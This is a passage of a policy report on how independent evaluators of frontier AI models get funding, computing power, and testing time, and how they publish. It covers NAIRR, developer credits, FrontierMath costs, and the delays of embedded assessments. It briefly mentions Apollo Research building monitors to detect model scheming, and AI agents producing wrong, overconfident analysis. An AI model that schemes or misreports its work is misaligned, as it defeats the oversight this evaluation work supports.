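Congress could add the missing protection by requiring the testing body to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days. The body could withhold classified details and trade secrets but would have to list what it had withheld and explain why. It would also have to publish the date and subject of any test whose results were entirely secret. A president could still replace the director, but Congress and the public would be able to see that a report was missing.

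Hatheway would spread the work further, among independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with money from both government and charities. A hostile administration could cut its share of their funding, but it could not dismiss all their directors or order them to stop publishing. The institutes would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and their own computers to repeat the developers' safety tests.

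## Who can supply computing power for safety research and evaluation?

Safety researchers can download an open-weight model and run it on any suitable processors, which a university, government, charity or cloud company can supply. They can't download a closed model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so to evaluate one they need access from its developer or from a cloud company that sells the model under an agreement with the developer.

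### What an outside funder can and cannot buy

Suppose a foundation gives two teams $500,000 each for computing. One team studies an open-weight model, so it can move to another cloud company if its first one raises prices or closes its account. The other team evaluates a closed model, which it can use at the normal price for as long as the developer allows its questions. If the developer suspends the team's account, a cloud partner may still sell access to the same model, but only on terms the developer has agreed to. If the team needs an unreleased version, or one without safeguards, it cannot buy access at any price unless the developer agrees.

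In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work on testing models' capabilities. It warned in its call for proposals that the access some developers gave evaluators before release "cannot be relied on" as security requirements tightened, so it also invited research into testing models without direct access to them.

Researchers with enough money can get the computing power to study open-weight models, but many have little money. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common research processor, typically holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need ten of them just to load the model.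 Compressing the weights would reduce that number, but it might change the behaviour the researcher wants to study.

### Public and nonprofit computers

The largest American programme open to these researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). NAIRR mostly gives researchers time on computers that universities and national laboratories run, along with services that companies contribute. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) listed five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class processors, besides older ones. That is less than a tenth of the number Meta used to train its Llama model, and NAIRR's users must share these machines with other scientists.

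According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page *NAIRR Program*, US-based researchers at universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply for computing time, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. METR could therefore apply, and so could a small company with a federal grant that is building its own model. Applicants send a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. Recipients have 12 months to use their allocation and must make their research openly available, which could be a problem for an evaluator whose results would help someone build a weapon.

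Every supplier, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Dahan notes that applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private suppliers. This protects researchers who have criticised a private supplier, but it doesn't help evaluators who need closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both supply NAIRR.

Safety has become less prominent in NAIRR's aims. The first call for proposals gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, including ways to assure that a model "obeys safety guarantees", according to NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Even then, the first 35 awards ranged from language model safety to mapping permafrost with satellite images, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The six focus areas in force in January 2026 mention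 interpretability, security and trust, but not safety by name.

NSF counts more than 800 research projects but doesn't break them down by subject, so safety's share is unclear. The closest estimate comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which estimated that 10% to 15% of NSF's annual AI funding from 2018 to 2022 went to trustworthy AI. That estimate covers grants of money made before NAIRR existed and includes work on fairness and privacy. The share of NAIRR's computing that goes to research on catastrophic risks could be much smaller.

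NSF's latest awards, worth about $140 million, will do more to organise access than to add processors, and only $3.5 million of the money clearly pays for processors. The agency is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to coordinate NAIRR's suppliers, run its website and help users, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, but the hubs' partners must find the hardware themselves, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). A third award, of $5 million, includes the $3.5 million for processors, which will buy chips for a computing centre in Texas to run AI models for researchers across the country, according to the chips' manufacturer, SambaNova (2026).

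California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, doesn't exist yet. A state law, SB 53, created a consortium to plan it and requires a report by 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Under the law's text, published by Counsel Stack, the consortium is to try to place the cluster within the University of California and to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The initiative takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to California Compute, an advocacy site. Safety researchers who want to use CalCompute could therefore influence its rules now, while the consortium is still deciding who will qualify.

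European governments have committed more money. California Compute puts the budget of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, at €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and that of the UK's AI Research Resource at £300 million. EuroHPC's budget also pays for computers used in other scientific work. Its AI Factories combine supercomputers with technical help and are free for researchers, but they also serve start-ups, some of which develop models. Safety researchers may therefore have to compete for computing time with the kind of company they study.

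Two smaller American projects are closer to what safety researchers need. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built a cluster for outside safety researchers, so they do not have to compete with projects in other fields for computing time. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with NSF money, runs large open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations from their own computers, so someone with four processors can study a model that needs ten. A developer could offer evaluators a similar service for a closed model, but NSF could not do so without the model's weights.

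The table compares the six programmes. Dashes mark details that are unclear.

| Programme | Owner | Capacity or budget | Who can use it | Who allocates it | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | NSF leads; universities, laboratories and companies own the machines | 1,360 H100-class processors, shared, plus older ones and company services | US researchers, nonprofits and small firms with federal grants | Peer reviewers, then a committee that includes suppliers | Not reported separately |
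| CalCompute | California, if the legislature funds it | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI Factories | EU and host countries | Part of a €7 billion programme | European researchers and companies | EuroHPC and the host centres | — |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK government | £300 million | UK-based researchers | — | — |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | Nonprofit | — | Safety researchers | The centre | Nearly all |
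| National Deep Inference Fabric | Northeastern University leads | Large open-weight models on shared machines | Researchers | — | Mostly research on how models work |

### Credits from developers

Developers give some researchers free or cheaper use of their closed models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the public terms of ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing. Frontier-model developers ran six of them, including one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic that give credits. Others give seats, which are user accounts on a subscription plan. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Seats help scientists who use Claude as a tool, but credits better suit an evaluator who wants to send a model thousands of automated requests.

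Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. They were much less clear about what happened after an award. Six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of how people used it or what they achieved. Between five and seven did not say who was liable for how it was used. This figure is a range because Lavinda had an AI model classify the terms twice, and the results differed on liability, though they matched on duration.

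A programme's public terms often leave it unclear whether a developer can withdraw credits halfway through a project. If the developer has not said how long access will last, ending it early breaks no stated promise about duration. Credits also do not necessarily exempt a researcher from the ordinary terms of use, so she could still lose her account for asking dangerous questions.

Donated resources can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to a researcher's findings. In January 2026 NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Dahan gave no reason, and nothing suggests the companies were punishing anyone. But a researcher who had planned a project around one of those services would have had to find another.

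A university can also stop a researcher from using an award. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace for her own team, but her university required a review even for free AI tools and had not made a decision when her study ended. This is only one case, and the author's own, but it suggests that developers should track how many recipients start using their credits, as she recommends, as well as how many credits they award.

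### What a thorough test costs

Safety evaluators rarely publish their computing costs, but Epoch AI has done so for a mathematics test with a similar structure. In its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, an AI agent tries to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Software checks the proofs, so Epoch does not have to pay experts to mark them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 per attempt.

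At that limit, one run costs at most 68 × $300, or $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All of Astra's attempts together cost over $220,000.

The $20,400 ceiling understates what Astra's run cost. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when Epoch tested it, so Epoch's software calculated costs using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about twice as much. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. Epoch corrected the scores by excluding a solution that had cost $405. Its published figure of roughly $20,000 for the run appears to count each failure at $300.

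| Testing | Cost |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt per problem, charged at the $300 limit | $20,400 |
| All five models, charged the same way | $102,000 |
| Astra's official run at its actual prices | about $36,000–38,000 |
| All of Astra's attempts | over $220,000 |

Most of the money went on failed attempts. Astra's 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total. An evaluator looking for a rare dangerous ability also has to pay for failures, because it can't tell beforehand which attempts will succeed. Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each. If a model has a one-in-three chance of succeeding each time, a single attempt will miss the ability 67% of the time, and five attempts will still miss it 13% of the time.

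Suppose a small evaluator has $1 million a year, including salaries, and wants to test six new models. Runs like Epoch's official one would cost $122,400 for all six, about 12% of its budget. Testing all six as thoroughly as Epoch tested Astra would cost $1.32 million, more than its whole budget. The evaluator can pay for a quick test itself, but a thorough one would require a large grant or a developer's credits, and credits would weaken its independence. If it runs only the quick test, it should report the number of attempts and the spending limit, so that readers don't mistake a failure to find an ability for evidence that the model lacks it.

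The developer can keep trying with more computing power or a newer model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch had found solutions to five.

### Ways to depend less on developers

Having several suppliers would protect research on open-weight models well. When three companies' clouds were on pause at NAIRR, its users could still apply for Microsoft's, IBM's or Voltage Park's, as well as the government-funded machines. Having several suppliers does little to protect a test of Claude, because every company that sells Claude depends on Anthropic. An evaluator can still reduce what it needs from the developer. If 40% of its tokens go on writing code, marking answers and general research, it could do that work with an open-weight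 model on public computers and need the developer only for the tests themselves.

Under *prepaid allowances*, a developer would commit a fixed amount of use to an intermediary at the start of each year. A pooled fund could pay for it, or the developer could donate it. The intermediary would choose the evaluators, and the contract would stop the developer from reducing the allowance after a bad result. Universities already do something similar on a small scale. Among the programmes Lavinda studied, a University of Toronto institute awards credits for Claude and a Stanford institute awards credits for Google's cloud.

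NAIRR is also close to this arrangement, since it allocates access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after outside reviewers have judged the proposals. NSF could protect evaluators better by removing the companies' representatives from decisions about those proposals and asking the companies to commit their contributions for several years.

An allowance set as a fixed number of tokens on the developer's newest model would keep its value better than one set in dollars. If an intermediary had bought $220,000 of use when GPT-5.6 Sol was the newest model, it could have run only about half as many tests on Astra as on Sol. The contract should also protect approved testers from having their accounts suspended and specify whether the allowance covers unreleased models. Without that last term, the intermediary would have no say over the use of unreleased models, for which outside testing matters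 most.

*A law* could require developers to provide computing power at cost for approved evaluations. The European code comes close for developers that sign it, because they promise some evaluators free access after a model's release. A law could also cover unreleased models and developers that refuse to sign, and evaluators would no longer have to ask developers for a favour.

Legislators would have to define "at cost". If a developer could include a share of what it spent on training the model, the at-cost price might be higher than the normal price. A narrower definition would cover only the electricity, equipment and staff needed to run the tests. If those came to 40% of the normal price, the small evaluator could test all six models thoroughly for $528,000 instead of $1.32 million. That would still take more than half its budget, so the duty would work best alongside a pooled fund.

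Developers could object that they have no computing power to spare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Computing time given to an evaluator therefore has to come from customers or from the company's own research.

Gan modelled whether computing power for safety work should come from research on more capable models or from serving customers. In his main scenario, once that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power, taking from it achieves the same reduction in risk with less loss to customers. One developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs were for purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan's result depends on assumptions about risk and about how quickly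 customers could use computers freed from research, so it is a weak basis for setting an exact quota.

A quota of that kind matters for large commitments, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to alignment research. Outside evaluation needs far less computing power. Even at full price, all of Epoch's work on Astra cost less than Anthropic spends on computing in five minutes. A duty to serve evaluators would also be easier to enforce than a quota for a developer's own safety research, because an evaluator's use can be metered through its own account, whereas a developer could relabel product research as safety work.

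A developer that resented the duty could comply slowly. It might place evaluators behind paying customers or limit them to a few requests a minute, so that a three-day test took three weeks. The law should therefore specify the price, a minimum speed and which versions of the model the developer has to provide.

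## How much time do these arrangements take?

The AI Safety Fund took most of a year to announce the results of its second round. The last of its calls for proposals closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum named the 11 grantees on 11 December, 45 to 49 weeks later. Anyone who met an earlier call's deadline may have waited even longer. Some grantees may have been paid before the announcement, which said they "have received" funding but gave no dates for individual awards.

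The delay hurts some projects more than others. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming and can test them on whichever models exist when it finishes. The delay matters more for Morgan State University's comparison of how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, because the results will describe the tools of a particular year.

The Alignment Project, a British programme that gives some recipients cloud computing credits as well as money, was faster. Applications closed in September 2025, and it made its first awards about five months later, in February 2026. That schedule suits a year-long study but is too slow to provide computing power to an evaluator who hears about a model two weeks before its release.

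### From pledge to contract

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced 33 days later that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI announced its four agreements 65 days after the pledge, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, so at least one agreement was ready slightly earlier. But Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, at least 80 days after the pledge.

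A new evaluator would probably wait longer than Anthropic's 33 days. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise that ran from August to October, so METR was already at work when Amodei made his pledge. But OpenAI also knew METR well and still took almost twice as long to offer narrower access. The argument over who would control publication contributed to the delay at both companies.

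### Testing and publication

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. SecureBio had access to Astra for four business days in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had a continuing arrangement to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 it tested them every week on GPT-5 and Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company statement. OpenAI may not have supplied GPT-5 at the start. These cases are too few to show whether testing windows are shrinking, and the evaluators were asking different questions.

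After testing, an evaluator may have to wait for permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers. The testers had to submit their publications for written approval, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's reply. Results from an unreleased model counted as confidential, so a tester could not warn the public before the release without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently. An evaluator could therefore avoid the approval step by repeating its tests after the release, but a warning would be less useful by then.

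Approval can be quick when a launch is approaching. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol and published it on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI previewed the model. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 also came out on launch day.

METR's broader reports, which were not tied to a launch date, took longer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It published the results 64 days later, after the companies had approved its use of their non-public information. They also saw a draft of the public report a week before publication. Any company could leave silently before giving this approval, so the approval stage could have removed a company from the report as well as delaying it.

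### How quickly does the leading model change?

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the median time in the lead on this index was about seven weeks. The last column of the table divides each delay by seven weeks.

| Stage | Case | Start and end | Elapsed time | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant decision | AI Safety Fund, second round | Last call closed January 2025; grantees named 11 December | 45–49 weeks, or less if some awards came earlier | 6.4–7 |
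| Grant and computing credits | Alignment Project | Applications closed September 2025; first awards February 2026 | About 5 months | About 3 |
| Contract | Anthropic and METR | Pledge 12 September 2026; access announced 15 October | 33 days | 0.7 |
| Contract | OpenAI and four evaluators | Pledge 12 September 2026; agreements announced 16 November | 65 days | 1.3 |
| Contract and preparation | OpenAI and Transluce | Pledge 12 September 2026; work due to start in early December | At least 80 days | At least 1.6 |
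| Testing before release | METR, GPT-5 | Access began four weeks before the August 2025 release | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| Testing before release | SecureBio, Astra | 2026 | 4 business days | 0.1 |
| Testing before release | UK AI Security Institute, Agent and GPT-5 | Weekly from May 2025; GPT-5 released in August | At least 2 months | About 1.3 or more |
| Testing without a release | METR, agents at four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
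| Review and publication | METR, the same four companies | 16 March to 19 May 2026 | 64 days | 1.3 |
| Assessment, review and publication | METR, Anthropic's August risk report | Models as of 15 July 2026; review published 5 November | 113 days | 2.3 |

An evaluation is still useful after a new model takes the lead, because customers may keep using the older one for months. The change matters more when the evaluation is supposed to describe the most capable systems. The leading model could have changed six or seven times while applicants to the AI Safety Fund waited for the Forum to announce the grants.

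Models inside a company also change faster than its public releases suggest. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When METR published its review of the August risk report, at least two of these models were newer than the ones the report covered.

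### When is delay useful?

It took 113 days for the public to learn from that review that METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic may have heard METR's view sooner, but an early warning is much less useful to legislators if it takes 16 weeks to reach them.

METR's other report of 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, benefited from a longer investigation. The work lasted 11 weeks, so METR could include models that Anthropic finished during that time. A two-week review in August would have missed the last of these models and might have understated the acceleration.

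Developers' methods can also improve if outsiders have time to criticise them. Before the release of the gpt-oss open-weight models, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's method for estimating the harm someone could do by retraining the models. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response.

Extra time sometimes helps a review only because the model is already in use. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the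 model had automated research in any key field. If the later evidence had been alarming, it would have come too late to stop the release.

Delays were useful when they gave evaluators time to examine a model or question a method, but weeks of waiting for a signature or an approval could leave less time for that work.

### How a fixed release date makes testing shallower

Suppose a developer finishes a model 20 working days before its release. An evaluator needs four days to connect its software, 12 to run tests, and four to check the results and write a report. If the lawyers take ten days to agree on access, setup and the report still take eight of the remaining ten. A delay of half the available time therefore cuts testing by five-sixths, from 12 days to two.

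The evaluator can make 20 attempts a day at a dangerous task that the model completes once in every 100 tries. In 12 days it would make 240 attempts and have a 91% chance of seeing at least one success. In two days it would make 40 attempts and have a 33% chance. If it saw no successes, it could truthfully report that it saw no dangerous behaviour, but readers who did not know that testing had been cut by ten days would find this more reassuring than they should.

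A shortage of time also affected the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### Standing contracts and earlier access

A *standing contract* settles the legal terms before a model is ready. In the example, it would restore all ten lost days, allowing the full 12 days of testing. The UK AI Security Institute's weekly tests show that a developer can work with an outside evaluator continuously. METR likewise designed its Frontier Risk Report as an exercise it could repeat periodically without waiting for a release.

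The contract has to cover scope and access as well as confidentiality. In November, METR and OpenAI still had not agreed on the scope of their second monitoring test. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. An appeal that took two weeks would use up a third of the pilot. A contract could require an answer within two working days and extend the assessment by the time lost if the company missed that deadline.

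*Access during training* lets an evaluator prepare its tests on an unfinished version of the model. In the example, this would save the four days of setup. Even if the lawyers still took ten days over access to the final model, the evaluator would have six days for testing, and its chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour would rise from 33% to 70%. OpenAI promised in September to open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Evaluators would still need time with the finished model, which may be more capable than the early version, as GPT-4 was.

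Earlier access also helps with dangers that a pre-release test would find too late. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. For those models, the evaluator needs to finish before internal use expands.

### Faster grants and faster publication

With *rolling grants*, a fund accepts applications all year. Suppose a fund has one deadline a year and takes five months to choose the winners. A researcher whose idea comes at a random time waits an average of six months for the deadline and five more for the decision. If the fund met monthly and took six weeks to review each proposal, the average wait would be about two months. However, the fund could no longer compare all the proposals side by side, and it might run out of money before the best one arrived. Reserving part of its budget for each quarter could limit the risk of running out.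 Rolling grants would help evaluators hire staff and build tests in advance, but they would not shorten negotiations with a developer.

Publication needs a deadline too. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a conclusion that a safety test was poor. A contract could delay publication of dangerous details by up to 30 days and let evaluators publish everything else immediately.

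Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee could act on a serious finding while OpenAI and Transluce were still arguing over redactions to the public version. It will also be able to read results about internal-only models, which Transluce cannot publish.

### Should a release wait for the report?

A developer could promise not to release a model until the evaluator had finished its report. The developers object that this would slow them down. According to Reuters, they presented outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely "without slowing its development".

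Waiting for an evaluation could be expensive. METR's Frontier Risk Report took 92 days from the start of the assessment to publication. At the median pace, the lead on Epoch's index changes almost twice in that time. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 5%, a 92-day wait would have cost about $850 million in sales. Competitors that had not promised to wait could take some of its customers permanently. A slow evaluator could also delay a harmless model without finding anything wrong.

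These are good reasons to reject an unlimited wait, but a short wait with a deadline is easier to defend. A developer could agree to wait up to 20 working days from the day the evaluator's access works. Slow access would delay the developer's launch, giving its lawyers a reason to hurry. If the evaluator needed longer, the developer could release the model with a notice that the report was unfinished. At the same assumed 5%, four weeks would cost at most about $260 million, and less if the developer was still running its own final tests. A law that imposed the same wait on every large developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage.

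A limited launch could further reduce the burden of waiting for an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that, at the US government's request, the company first offered its new models to a small group of trusted partners and planned to make them generally available in the following weeks. During a preview like this, evaluators could finish their work with evidence from real use, and the developer could hold general release until they reported. The developer of an open-weight model would have to wait for the report before giving anyone a copy that it could not take back.
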